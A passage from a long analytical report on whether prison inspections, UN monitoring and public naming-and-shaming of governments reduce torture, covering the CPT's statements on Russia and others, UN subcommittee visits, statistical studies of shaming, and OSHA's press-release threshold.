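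Bulgaria's record is more mixed. After the 2015 statement, it changed its prison law in 2017 and gave prisoners new ways to challenge bad conditions. The CPT was not solely responsible for this, because the European Court of Human Rights had ordered Bulgaria to act two months before the statement. The 2021 statement was about psychiatric patients and people in care homes. A delegation that returned in 2023 found some progress, but Bulgaria had not carried out many long-standing recommendations on psychiatric hospitals. In November 2026, the CPT was still discussing psychiatric hospitals and prisons with Bulgarian ministers. Bulgaria has also accepted automatic publication of the CPT's reports, but this openness has not led it to correct its failures quickly.

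Belgium is the clearest example of a government doing what the CPT called for in a public statement. The CPT had objected that strikes by prison staff left inmates without basic care, and in 2019 Belgium passed a law requiring a minimum level of service during strikes. A specific demand like this is easier to meet than a demand to rebuild a prison system.

Judging Article 10(2) only by these cases would be unfair, because the CPT makes a statement after quieter methods have failed, so the countries on the list are the hardest cases. Some governments may have improved their prisons to avoid a statement, particularly after receiving the letter that opens the procedure, but outsiders have no reliable way to count them. Whether monitoring reduces torture across many countries is a separate question, and answering it also requires evidence from countries without a statement.

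Public criticism has not always ended the CPT's access. Turkey, Greece, Bulgaria and Belgium all admitted the committee again after it criticised them publicly. The CPT has visited Turkey 36 times, more than any other state. Russia kept admitting delegations for two years after the fourth public statement against it.

### Russia closes its prisons

Russia joined the convention in 1998. By 2021 the CPT had made 30 visits there and covered them in 27 reports, but Russia had consented to the publication of only four. The CPT's first four public statements about Russia, issued between 2001 and 2019, all concerned the North Caucasus, the region that includes Chechnya. They were one of the few ways the public could learn anything about what delegates had found there.

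In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of Europe expelled Russia. The anti-torture convention is also open to states outside the organisation, so Russia still had to admit inspectors, but it stopped doing so. The CPT's *Public statement concerning the Russian Federation* (2024) reports that the committee wrote in February and March 2024 to ask what arrangements Russia would make for a visit, including for its delegates' legal immunities. The committee also asked about the death in prison of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It received no constructive reply. In July it opened the Article 10(2) procedure and invited Russia to comment, but Russia did not reply.

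The CPT published its fifth statement on 18 November 2024. It said it had received information since 2021 that raised grave concerns about the treatment of detainees, but could not assess their treatment without visits. It also suggested that Russia could show good faith by releasing the 23 unpublished reports.

Two days later, the Russian Foreign Ministry answered publicly in its *Press release on the public statement of the European Committee* (2024). The ministry complained that the Council of Europe had been blocking the election of a new Russian member to the CPT since December 2023. It said Russia would resume dialogue once it had its seat back, and it called the request to release the reports blackmail.

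The complaint about the seat has some basis in the convention, which provides for one member per state party and sets out how to elect a member for a state outside the Council. But members do not represent their governments, and nothing in the convention lets a state suspend visits while its seat is empty. Bulgaria's seat was vacant at the end of 2025, and a delegation visited Bulgaria a few weeks later. The ministry also said the guarantees the CPT wanted went beyond the convention, but at least one did not, because the convention already gives members immunity from arrest.

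On 29 September 2025, President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the convention (Meduza, *Putin signs law finalizing Russia’s withdrawal from European anti-torture convention*, 2025). The Council of Europe received formal notice on 30 October (Council of Europe, 2025). Russia remained bound by the convention until the withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026, but the CPT did not regain access to the country in that time.

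### Could anything have worked?

The 2024 statement did not get the CPT back into Russia's prisons. It probably did not cause Russia's withdrawal either, since Russia had already stopped admitting the CPT and gave the dispute over the seat as its reason for leaving. By then the Council of Europe had little left to threaten Russia with, because it had already imposed its heaviest penalty, expulsion.

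In July 2024 the CPT issued a public statement about Azerbaijan's outright refusal to cooperate. In September 2025 a delegation returned for a twelve-day visit that included a detention centre run by the state security service. Azerbaijan was still a member of the Council of Europe, and an Azerbaijani sat on the committee. The visit might have happened without the statement, but the case suggests that publicity works better on a government that still wants something from the inspectors' parent organisation.

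The failure of the earlier statements on Russia is harder to excuse. Between 2001 and 2019, Russia was a member of the Council of Europe and wanted to remain one, so the CPT had more influence than it did later. Yet the Council's *The CPT and the Russian Federation* shows the committee still calling in 2019 for effective investigations into alleged torture in the North Caucasus. By that measure escalation had failed, and other European governments and parliamentarians bear part of the responsibility. In June 2019, three months after the fourth statement, the Council's parliamentary assembly restored the voting rights that the Russian delegation had lost over the annexation of Crimea. Its members had other reasons, including keeping Russians' access to the human rights court, but Russia could reasonably conclude that ignoring the CPT would have few consequences.

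The CPT had no right to publish the 23 reports without Russia's consent, but its discretion over public statements might have allowed it to summarise some of what it had learned. The 2024 statement contained no findings from any of the 30 visits. A fuller statement could have helped lawyers and campaigners, but it might also have exposed prisoners who had spoken in confidence and made other governments more guarded. It probably would not have got delegates into a Russian prison in 2024.

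Russian lawyers and journalists disagree about how much the formal exit changes. In RFE/RL's *Putin Marks Another Break From International Norms As Russia Exits Anti-Torture Pact*, human rights lawyer Yevgeny Smirnov said it would have no practical consequences because Russia had already stopped complying. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Breaking with convention* (2025) acknowledges the earlier non-compliance but argues that leaving will give prison authorities near-total impunity. For people in Russian prisons now, Smirnov is probably right. The exit will matter more if a future government wants inspectors back. Had Russia stayed in the convention, that government could have let them in, but now it would need an invitation from the Council of Europe to rejoin. The 23 reports also remain confidential.

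## United Nations visits and national inspectorates: does monitoring reduce torture?

The European committee visits Turkey more than any other country, but still only about once a year. Police officers who beat suspects have little to fear from inspectors who come so rarely. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a United Nations treaty also open to countries outside Europe, is meant to solve this with two sets of inspectors. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, an international body, visits rarely and reports in confidence, while a permanent inspectorate in each member state can visit often and may publish what it finds. The UN adopted the protocol in 2002, and it came into force in 2006.

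### What the protocol requires

The *2002 Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* covers any place, public or private, where people are confined on an official's orders or with an official's consent. The UN subcommittee it created chooses which places to visit and whom to interview, and can hold the interviews without witnesses. States must give it unrestricted access to information about the number of detainees, their treatment and their conditions.

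A government can object to a visit to a particular place only for urgent reasons that temporarily prevent it, such as a natural disaster or serious disorder inside. It cannot object because of an urgent interrogation, as it can under the European convention, or solely because it has declared a state of emergency. The protocol also applies to every part of a federal country, a rule that later caused trouble in Australia.

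National inspectorates have similar rights to enter, get information and talk to detainees in private. The state must fund them and guarantee their independence. Officials must consider and discuss their recommendations but do not have to follow them. Each state has a year to set up its inspectorate, although it can postpone this, and some have taken much longer. In 2018, 14 countries were on the subcommittee's list of those that had substantially failed to set one up, according to UN Geneva (2018).

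The United Nations subcommittee and the national inspectorates have different rules on secrecy. The subcommittee sends its report confidentially to the government and, where relevant, to the national inspectorate, which can press the government to carry out the recommendations. The government can ask for the report to be published, and if it releases only part, the subcommittee may publish the rest.

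If a government refuses to cooperate or improve, the subcommittee can ask the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the main convention, to make a public statement or publish the subcommittee's report. The Committee against Torture can decide to do either by a simple majority. Under a similar rule, the European committee could have sought the release of the 23 reports that Russia withheld.

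The protocol does not impose the same confidentiality on national inspectorates. Governments must publish the inspectorates' annual reports, but the protocol has no rule on whether reports on individual visits should be public. Both UN and national inspectors need a person's express consent before publishing that person's data.

At both levels, officials also may not punish anyone for giving information to the inspectors, "whether true or false". Without those last words, an official could call a complaint a lie and punish the detainee for lying. Petersen (2018), a doctor and former vice-chair of the subcommittee, writes in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that people in Hungary could face slander charges if they accused named officers of ill-treatment through the ordinary complaints system.

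The rule is hard to enforce, because the state that has to protect a detainee also employs the guards who might retaliate. Subcommittee delegates leave after a week or so and may not return for years, whereas a national inspector can go back the following week to check on the detainee. In its first 15 years, the subcommittee made just over 80 visits to more than 60 countries, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia's credibility on human rights at risk*. It made ten visits in 2017, a busy year. At that rate, each of the 81 countries that had ratified the protocol by mid-2016 could expect a visit about once every eight years.

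### Visits that the subcommittee broke off

The subcommittee keeps its findings confidential, but it has spoken publicly when governments obstructed its visits. In September 2014 it suspended a visit to Azerbaijan because officials had kept delegates out of several places of detention, as UN News reported in *Citing 'official obstruction,' UN body dealing with torture suspends Azerbaijan visit* (2014). The government then promised full access, and a delegation returned in April 2015. Its leader, Aisha Shujune Muhammad, confirmed that the government had kept its promise, although detainees still lacked some basic legal safeguards, according to UN News' *During Azerbaijan visit, UN experts welcome 'unhindered access' to places of detention*. Azerbaijan's cooperation with inspectors did not last, as the European committee's 2024 statement shows.

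In May 2016 Ukraine refused to let UN delegates into places where they suspected the Security Service was holding people. The justice ministry said this was because the delegation included a Russian citizen, according to *UN SPT delegation to re-visit Ukraine in September*. The protocol lets a state reject a particular outside expert before a visit, but not one of the subcommittee's own members.

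The subcommittee suspended the visit on 25 May and by 27 May was reporting constructive talks with the government. Ukrainian members of parliament, ministers and the ombudsman had also criticised the obstruction, according to the Human Rights House Foundation's *UN torture prevention body suspends Ukraine visit*. Delegates entered Security Service facilities in September, as the University of Bristol's *UN torture prevention body concludes Ukraine visit* (2016) reports. The delay gave the service more than three months to move anyone it was holding there, so the later visit could not fully replace the one it had blocked.

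Rwanda did not give way after the subcommittee's delegates broke off a seven-day visit on the fifth day in October 2017. The delegates could not enter some places or keep certain interviews confidential, and they feared reprisals against people they had interviewed, according to African Eye Report's *Prevention of Torture* (2017). The government accused the subcommittee of bad faith and said it would "consider its options" regarding the protocol (The EastAfrican, *Rwanda clashes with UN agency after team terminates probe*, 2017). The subcommittee decided in February 2018 to resume the visit but cancelled it later that year, again citing a lack of cooperation (The EastAfrican, *UN anti-torture team cancels Rwanda visit, again*).

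When delegates walk out, as they did in Rwanda, they can no longer check on the people who have already talked to them. But if they stay and accept the restrictions, they may put more people at risk, and the government can say that the UN has inspected its prisons.

Australia's national government supported the subcommittee's visit in October 2022, but the states of New South Wales and Queensland would not give delegates full access to prisons and mental health facilities. The subcommittee suspended the visit, then ended it in February 2023. Its chair, Suzanne Jabbour, praised the federal authorities' cooperation but said the two states had still not resolved the problem, according to Dawn's *UN panel terminates visit to Australia* (2023). The federal government replied that delegates had completed successful visits almost everywhere else. Under the protocol, those visits did not excuse the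 states' refusals, but the federal government, which had signed the treaty, did not run the prisons in question.

Delegates gained access after the announcements in two of the four cases, but four cases are too few to establish whether the announcements were the cause. Private negotiations were also under way, and Ukraine's government faced critics at home. The announcements did not disclose what delegates had seen inside, but they gave governments a reason to restore access.

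### How Carver and Handley measured torture

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley led a team of more than 20 researchers in a four-year study of whether any of this reduces torture, published in 2016 as the book *Does Torture Prevention Work?*. The Association for the Prevention of Torture, a Geneva organisation that promotes detention monitoring, commissioned and paid for the research. Carver says in an article of the same title that he and Handley agreed to do it only after the association guaranteed their independence.

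The study covered Argentina, Chile, Ethiopia, Georgia, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kyrgyzstan, Norway, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Tunisia, Turkey and the United Kingdom from 1985 to 2014. It treated each country in each year as a separate observation, giving 480 in total. The researchers also wrote detailed histories of 14 of the countries.

Measuring torture was difficult because it happens in secret and governments often start recording it only when they decide to stop it. A country that becomes more open can therefore look as if it has become more brutal. Existing indices relied on the text of annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and one of them made torture look far more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia. Carver and Handley's team checked such reports against other documents and interviews, then gave each country a score from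 0 to 5 for each year:

- Frequency contributed between 0 and 3 points, from no torture to routine torture.
- Geographical spread added a point if torture occurred throughout the country.
- Severity added a point if the methods, or their duration and combination, were especially severe.

Petersen objects that very different situations can get the same score. A few cases of severe torture across a whole country would score 3, and so would routine use of less severe methods in half of it. He also fears that police could improve a country's score by switching to methods that are easier to hide. Carver and Handley reply that they did not judge severity by whether torture left marks, and that a change to less severe methods is a real change, even if those methods are still torture.

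The researchers then scored 66 preventive measures from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully in effect). They sorted the measures into four groups and scored law separately from practice. In nearly every case, practice was more closely linked to the amount of torture than the law was.

| Group of measures | Examples of good practice | Link between practice and less torture |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in custody | Police tell the family, allow a lawyer and use only official places of detention | Strongest |
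| Investigation and prosecution | Prosecutors receive complaints and convict torturers | Second strongest |
| Monitoring | Inspectors visit often, interview detainees and publish findings | Moderate |
| Complaints bodies | Officials investigate complaints and refer them to prosecutors | Weak, with no measurable preventive effect |

### How much of the effect belongs to monitoring

The moderate result for monitoring comes from comparing it with torture without accounting for other conditions in the country. Carver and Handley also ran a multiple regression, which estimates the link between each factor and torture while holding the others constant. The factors included the grouped measures, democracy, armed conflict, economic development and population. In this regression, only the practice of safeguards in custody had a nearly consistent, statistically significant link to less torture.

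In *Yes, Torture Prevention Works* (2016), the Association for the Prevention of Torture states that monitoring has "a direct effect" in reducing torture, but reports the regression result only in an endnote. The claim is stronger than the statistics justify. The country histories offer some support for it, but the effect of monitoring is hard to separate from that of other reforms.

The regression could also understate how much monitoring helps. Suppose inspectors reduce torture by persuading the police to let every suspect call a lawyer. Because the regression holds access to lawyers constant, its estimate of monitoring's effect leaves out much of the inspectors' contribution. Petersen makes a version of this argument, and points out that the study did not analyse the effects of monitors' recommendations. Carver and Handley accept that monitors may bring about better safeguards, but they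 maintain that the safeguards are the main cause of the reduction in torture. They cite the United Kingdom as a country that introduced safeguards without prompting from a monitoring body.

Both positions can be right, because they address different questions. A government choosing its first reform should probably start with access to lawyers, phone calls to families and independent doctors. An outside organisation that cannot change police procedure itself needs to know whether inspections would get the government to act, which the study did not test. In at least one case, inspectors got a government to act on the research. The Royal Geographical Society's *Effective torture prevention* reports that Uruguay now bases its monitoring of police custody on the findings, as a direct result of the subcommittee's involvement. Carver and Handley have also independently assessed the United Kingdom's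 national inspectorate since the study.

The best evidence for frequent visits comes from Georgia. From late 2004 until 2006, its Public Defender's Office visited every police station in the capital, Tbilisi, every few days, with the interior ministry's support. The country study describes a very clear effect on how police handled detainees, and Petersen attributes a dramatic fall in police torture to the visits. But Georgia was reforming its police at the same time, and concerns about torture then shifted to its prisons, where the number of inmates had risen sharply. In Turkey, some abuse moved out of formal custody after the rules on custody became stricter.

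Petersen argues that averaging Georgia with countries that inspectors rarely visited hides what intensive monitoring can achieve. Carver and Handley reply that the analysis accounted for this difference by giving weaker monitoring a lower score. But it did so only roughly, because there were just three possible scores, and a country with very frequent visits might get the same score as one with regular visits.

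Several other limits affect how far the results apply to the UN system:

- Only Georgia and the United Kingdom had a working national inspectorate under the protocol during the period. Both gave the role to existing institutions in 2009, so Georgia's intensive visits came before its inspectorate had that status.
- The study counted only torture in formal custody. Much of what inspectors try to improve, such as overcrowding and conditions in psychiatric hospitals, fell outside it.
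- A country's torture score probably changes little from one year to the next, so 480 country-years contain much less information than 480 separate countries would.

### Private interviews and published findings

The study was not designed to compare confidential with public monitoring, and its scoring makes such a comparison difficult. National monitors got points for publishing their findings as well as for frequent visits and interviews. The researchers also recorded whether governments allowed international inspectors to publish. A high monitoring score therefore often means that inspectors both held private interviews and published their findings.

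The individual measures are more informative. Of all the monitoring practices, the absence of sanctions against monitors was most strongly linked to less torture, followed by interviews with detainees. Publishing reports was also significantly linked to less torture. Petersen thinks publication helps by influencing public opinion and politicians' willingness to act. But the causation could run the other way, since a government whose police torture fewer people has less reason to suppress a report or threaten the monitors who wrote it.

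The results do not support the idea that monitors must keep their findings secret to be effective. They also do not show that the Red Cross or the UN subcommittee would do better by publishing. Governments might stop letting them in if they did. Inspectors can publish what they learned about a prison and still protect the identities of detainees who talked to them. Carver and Handley regarded protecting these detainees as very important, although they did not analyse reprisals systematically.

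A better test of secrecy's effect would compare the same countries before and after they changed their rules on publication. Researchers could start with the twenty European states that have accepted automatic publication. But these governments volunteered, perhaps because they were already planning to improve their prisons, and researchers would have to allow for that.

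## Public denunciation of governments: what the studies of naming and shaming found

Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch investigate abuses, publish what they find and name the governments responsible. Amnesty began in London in 1961 as a campaign for people imprisoned for their opinions, and Human Rights Watch began in New York in 1978. They do not have to agree with a government on what they may publish, because they have no treaty right to enter its prisons and make no promise of silence. They visit a country when they can, but they can also work from across the border.

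Researchers disagree about whether public denunciation makes governments behave better. Much of the disagreement is statistical. Governments attract criticism because they commit abuses, so it is hard to tell what the criticism itself changed.

### Investigating without permission

Most investigations start with testimony. Researchers interview survivors, witnesses, relatives and lawyers, usually one at a time, and check the accounts against one another. They then look for evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. A doctor can examine a former prisoner's scars. Court files may show that several defendants signed confessions in identical words, and a leaked order may identify the unit that ran a detention site. Satellite images can narrow down when a village burned, and researchers can locate a video by matching its landmarks to a map.

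Before publishing, the researchers normally send the government their main findings and ask for a reply, but they do not need its consent to publish. After publication they brief journalists and lobby politicians, while Amnesty's members write appeals for named prisoners. According to Canadian Lawyer, Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch for almost three decades, thought it was best to reach the public in the country where the abuse was taking place. He also thought it useful to reach the public in other countries if their governments gave that country aid or traded with it.

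Relying on witness testimony works badly for closed institutions. Red Cross delegates could enter the cells at Abu Ghraib, whereas a campaigner would have had to wait for someone to get out and talk. The witnesses who reach a researcher are also unusual, because they survived, got away and were willing to speak. Fifty consistent accounts can establish that police torture people, but not whether they tortured five hundred or five thousand. Campaigners also have trouble detecting improvement, because no new witnesses come forward when a prison stops beating its inmates.

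International groups get much of their information from local ones. Smidt, Perera and colleagues (2020) point out in *Silencing Their Critics* that some governments restrict local organisations to stop this flow of information. A government can therefore make outside reporting harder without expelling any foreigners.

### Why shaming can look harmful when it helps

Suppose police in one country torture 1,000 people this year, and a coming election would push the number to 1,200 next year. Campaigners denounce the government, which restrains its police a little, and the number rises only to 1,100. In a second country, police torture 50 people each year, and campaigners don't denounce its government.

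In this example, the denunciation spared 100 people from torture, but a researcher who compares the two countries next year will find 22 times as much torture in the one that campaigners denounced. Comparing changes over time is also misleading, because the number of people tortured rose by 100 in the denounced country and stayed flat in the other.

The error can also make denunciation look more effective than it is. If campaigners speak up after a massacre and the killing then subsides because the army has already won, the campaign will seem to have caused the decline.

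Factors other than severity also attract criticism, which makes the correction harder. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) notes that eleven countries got the worst possible score for political violence in 2000, but only three of them were among the targets of Amnesty's ten most intense campaigns that year. The United Kingdom and the United States were also among the ten. Earlier research had found that Amnesty wrote more about powerful countries and about abuses in which Western governments were complicit.

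### Better elections, no less torture

Hafner-Burton conducted the first global statistical study of the effects of naming and shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted criticism in Amnesty's press releases and background reports, articles about human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and condemnations by the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then compared this criticism with two measures of abuse in the following year. One covered political terror, her term for killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. The other covered political rights, such as fair elections and freedom for opposition parties.

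She concluded that governments often improved political rights after criticism but rarely reduced terror and sometimes increased it. Torture and disappearances both became slightly more common after criticism from more sources. On a torture scale from 0 to 2, each additional source was associated with a rise of about 0.05.

To deal with selection, Hafner-Burton controlled for earlier abuse, democracy, wealth, population, war and the treaties a country had joined. She also repeated the analysis using only countries that had been criticized at some point. She then used instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect abuse only by changing how much criticism a country gets. For terror, she used a country's number of military personnel and the share of UN votes it missed.

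The instruments for terror predicted criticism only weakly, and she advised particular caution about those results. One instrument, army size, is also doubtful because a large army may make repression easier regardless of criticism. With these instruments, the estimated increase in overall terror was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the improvement in political rights fell just short of statistical significance. The study is therefore better evidence that shaming failed to reduce terror than that it made terror worse.

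Measurement is also a problem, because the terror scores came from the US State Department's annual reports, and a campaign may prompt diplomats to record abuses they would otherwise have missed.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the pattern and illustrates both with Nigeria. Sani Abacha, the general who took power there in 1993, held local elections partly to satisfy foreign critics, but cancelled out that concession by having his security forces terrorise voters and jail opponents. After his death in 1998, Nigeria returned to civilian rule under Olusegun Obasanjo, and political rights improved dramatically. But ethnic and local fighting killed almost 1,000 people within a few months of the transition, and although Obasanjo could pass laws, he was unable to disarm the groups involved.

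In *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020) challenge the first explanation, which they call counteraction. In counteraction, a government improves the behaviour that critics are watching and offsets the improvement with another kind of abuse. If elections get fairer and torture increases after criticism, the fairer elections did not necessarily lead to the increase in torture. The criticism could have affected torture directly, or the government might have been about to use more torture anyway.

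They re-analysed Hafner-Burton's data and those of another well-known study. They assumed various sizes for the direct effect of outside pressure on the second kind of abuse, then checked how much was left for counteraction to explain. The evidence for counteraction was weak in both cases. Abacha may well have behaved as Hafner-Burton describes, but the global figures do not show that governments in general do.

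### Who else is applying pressure

Amnesty cannot cut off aid or cancel a trade deal, so its reports may matter mainly by influencing others who can. Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, tested this idea using Reuters reports about more than 400 human rights organisations. Their sample covered about 130 states from 1992 to 2004, with roughly 1,300 country-years.

Criticism by these organisations was associated with better treatment of people only when the country also had many human rights groups of its own, or when foreign governments, international bodies or prominent individuals joined in. The association was stronger when both conditions held. In *Shaming and blaming*, a summary of the research for OpenGlobalRights, Murdie and Davis report that pressure from abroad mattered more than local groups, and that it could be associated with improvement even where there were no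 local groups.

Murdie and Davis look at what accompanied the criticism, rather than simply comparing governments that campaigners criticise with those they leave alone. But foreign governments choose when to join a campaign, and they may prefer cases where the target already seems ready to give way. The campaign would then get credit for a change that was coming anyway.

More recent work also suggests that the critic's power matters. Zhou, Kiyani and Crabtree (2024), in *New Evidence that Naming and Shaming Influences State Human Rights Practices*, used automated text analysis to measure how strongly Amnesty and the US State Department criticised each country in their reports. Amnesty's criticism had no apparent influence on governments' behaviour, while the State Department's was associated with improvement. This is a correlation, and the State Department may be harsher on countries where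 it expects to have some influence.

The effect of criticism may also depend on the type of government. Using Western press coverage and Amnesty's appeals for individuals, Hendrix and Wong (2012) found in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty* that criticism was associated with improvement in autocracies. In democracies, and in hybrid regimes that mix democratic and authoritarian features, it was associated with no change or with worse abuse. They argue that people in a country with a free press and an opposition have already heard about the abuses, so they learn little from foreign criticism. In an autocracy, it may be the only information about abuses that people get.

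Hafner-Burton, using some of the same data, had not found that democracies responded better to criticism than other governments, which is at least compatible with this. But separating countries by type of government does not remove the selection problem. Amnesty may hear about a case in a democracy within days, and about one in a dictatorship only when the worst is over. Later improvement in the dictatorship would then owe less to Amnesty than it seems.

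*Shame on You* (Franklin, 2008) examined how seven Latin American governments responded to 873 protests and other challenges between 1981 and 1995. Governments that had faced human rights criticism were less repressive towards later challenges. The study links criticism to particular decisions more closely than annual national scores can, but it covers one region in a period when several of its dictatorships were giving way to elected governments.

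### When a government is already killing on a large scale

Krain (2012), in *J'Accuse!*, studied genocides and politicides (mass killings of people because of their political opposition) that were under way between 1976 and 2008. Criticism from Amnesty, the Western press and the UN Commission on Human Rights was in each case associated with less severe killing.

Every case in Krain's sample was already an atrocity, so the study avoided the most basic selection problem, which is comparing murderous governments with peaceful ones. But severity still varied within the sample, and publicity tends to peak when killing does. Killing is likely to decline somewhat after a peak whatever campaigners do.

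Another study of mass atrocities, summarised in Peace Science Digest, found that naming and shaming helped only in politicides. The study estimated that a single Amnesty report raised the chance that a politicide would become less severe from 63 to 66.5 per cent. This effect could save many lives if it is real, but it is small enough that modest errors in the data or the model could account for it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming*, a review of research on preventing atrocities, describes the overall findings as mixed.

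### A lottery at the United Nations

Randomization addresses the selection problem better than statistical controls do. Since 2008, the UN Human Rights Council has reviewed every member state in turn. Diplomats from other countries publicly question the government for three and a half hours and make recommendations, which averaged about 150 per review in the first two rounds. The council drew lots in September 2007 to decide the order, so a country's turn did not depend on whether it had just had a bad year for human rights.

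*International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt, 2025) uses the lottery to compare, from 2008 to 2020, countries under review with those whose turn had not come. The table gives the share of countries that took each action in a given year.

| Government action | Years without a review | Review years |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty for political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| First new trials of officials for human rights abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
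| New truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Schmidt suggests that governments under scrutiny do things that look good, such as freeing opponents, and avoid things that could produce new accusations. A truth commission, which is an official inquiry into past abuses, might do so by uncovering crimes that critics did not know about. The reviews had no detectable effect, good or bad, on torture, political killings or respect for human rights in general. Schmidt argues that this is because low-ranking officials commit many of these abuses, and ministers cannot stop them quickly even if they want to.

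The lottery makes this the most convincing of the studies on cause and effect, although the draw was not perfectly random, because the council set the review year for 56 states by when their membership terms ended. When Schmidt allowed for this in a stricter test, the results for trials and truth commissions became less certain, while the result for amnesties held up. The finding on truth commissions also rests on few cases, with 28 commissions in years without a review and one in review years.

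A review is also much gentler than a campaign by Amnesty, and every government knows that its turn will come. The study can detect what a government does differently in the year of its review, but not any restraint it shows every year because reviews exist. The changes did not last beyond the review year. A new trial or the release of a prisoner can still matter greatly to the people involved, but neither is good evidence that the police have changed.

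### Backlash, and the difference between friends and rivals

Some scholars think public criticism often makes matters worse. Snyder (2019) argues that shaming by outsiders can provoke anger and resistance, and that social science gives only tenuous support to a strategy based on shaming. A leader can present criticism of the government as an insult to the nation. Abacha's government did this in Nigeria with a book and a video that blamed foreign propaganda for the country's bad image. Criticism can also encourage a leader's domestic opponents, and the leader may then crack down before they become stronger. Hafner-Burton thought this was most likely around elections.

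Rochelle Terman, a political scientist who wrote *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), argues that the result depends on who is criticising whom, and that criticism from a rival is easy to dismiss as hostility. Her essay for Public Seminar gives an example from 2014, when the American senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China suggested renaming the American embassy's address "Snowden Street", after the man who had leaked US surveillance secrets, and neither side had much reason to reconsider how its own government behaved.

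A government finds criticism from an ally harder to dismiss than criticism from a rival, and it has a relationship with the ally to protect. But the ally also wants to protect that relationship and so tends to keep quiet, while condemning a rival carries little risk and may win votes at home. Terman told UChicago News that shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to help.

Some of Terman's evidence comes from the UN reviews. Governments went easier on their strategic partners, but a partner they did criticise was more likely to accept their recommendation than an identical one from another country. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and this research did not establish whether the government then treated anyone better. The research also mainly concerns criticism by states. Amnesty is neither an ally nor a rival, although a government can more easily portray it as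 a foreign agent if the government's rivals are repeating Amnesty's findings.

Researchers who find gains from public criticism have a good reply to claims that it backfires. Strezhnev and colleagues point out that anyone who blames criticism for growing repression must rule out that the government was becoming more authoritarian anyway. Schmidt looked for backlash in the UN reviews and found none. Angry speeches after a report do not prove that prisoners are worse off, since a government may denounce Amnesty in public while quietly releasing a prisoner.

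OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that the main benefit of shaming is deterring abuse before it starts. If a general decides against a massacre for fear of publicity, campaigners have nothing to report, so the success doesn't appear in the data as a case of shaming. This argument is plausible but hard to test, so it doesn't justify assuming that a large unseen benefit makes up for weak results elsewhere.

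Taken together, the studies give campaigners more reason to expect concessions that a leader can order, such as releasing a prisoner or holding an election, than a quick end to police torture. They also suggest that campaigns do better when foreign governments with some influence join, especially those friendly to the government being criticized. The evidence that shaming generally increases abuse is weak, but a campaign could still do harm in a particular country.

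### When publishing costs access

Myanmar's government shut out an investigator because of what she had said. Yanghee Lee, the UN's independent expert on the country, publicly criticised the government at the end of a visit in July 2017. In December it accused her of bias and barred her from returning. It had also refused to admit a UN fact-finding mission, which the Human Rights Council had created that March.

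Myanmar's army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, where they could talk freely. The UN mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses without entering Myanmar. Human Rights Watch used satellite images to identify 354 villages that fire had partly or completely destroyed. The images could not show who had lit the fires, but the refugees could describe the soldiers who came. In August 2018 the mission called for Myanmar's top generals to be investigated for genocide. It had less evidence about the Rohingya who had stayed behind, and it could not inspect the army's records.

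In November 2019 Israel deported Omar Shakir, Human Rights Watch's director for Israel and the Palestinian territories. The government relied on a law against people who promote boycotts of Israel, but Human Rights Watch said the real aim was to suppress its reporting. Shakir continued the work from abroad. In 2021 the organisation published a long report accusing Israeli authorities of the crime of apartheid, and Israel rejected the charge. Much of the evidence consisted of laws, planning documents and official statements, which a researcher can read anywhere.

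Russia closed the offices of Amnesty and Human Rights Watch in April 2022, weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but both continued to report on the country. In 2025 Russia declared Amnesty an "undesirable organisation", which exposes Russians who work with it to prosecution. Foreign staff can leave after an expulsion, but local sources who keep talking bear most of the risk.

Governments have also stayed away from the UN's peer reviews. Israel missed its session in January 2013, then took part that October after months of diplomatic pressure. The reviews are meant to cover every state, but Lane (2026) finds that states have refused to cooperate or withdrawn on several occasions. A forum can therefore lose access to governments even when they mostly criticise one another in diplomatic language.

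Murdie and Davis's results suggest that a campaign can still influence a government that has shut its borders, provided other states take up the case. But someone still has to obtain the evidence. North Korea refused to admit a UN commission of inquiry in 2013, so the commission held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington. More than 80 witnesses testified, and the commission interviewed about 240 others in confidence. From these accounts and satellite images of the prison camps, it concluded in 2014 that the government was committing crimes against humanity. However, many of the witnesses had left the country years earlier, and the commission could not talk to anyone still in a camp.

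## Companies under public and private scrutiny: workplace safety, nuclear power and AI scorecards

Companies face some pressures that governments mostly don't, such as workers quitting or a regulator shutting them down. The best study of shaming companies is easier to interpret than most studies of shaming states, because a US agency used a nearly arbitrary rule to decide which offenders to publicise.

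### Fines just above and just below $40,000

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in just over half of US states. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than one per cent of the 8 million workplaces they regulated. David Michaels, who took over the agency in 2009, wanted its inspections to influence employers that inspectors would never visit, an approach he called "regulation by shaming".

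In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. Each release named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. Only about one per cent of inspections led to fines that large, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*.

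*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the larger fine. The agency had not announced the threshold externally, so employers had no obvious reason to bargain their fines down to just below it. Johnson could therefore compare other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of an employer just above the threshold with those near an employer just below it.

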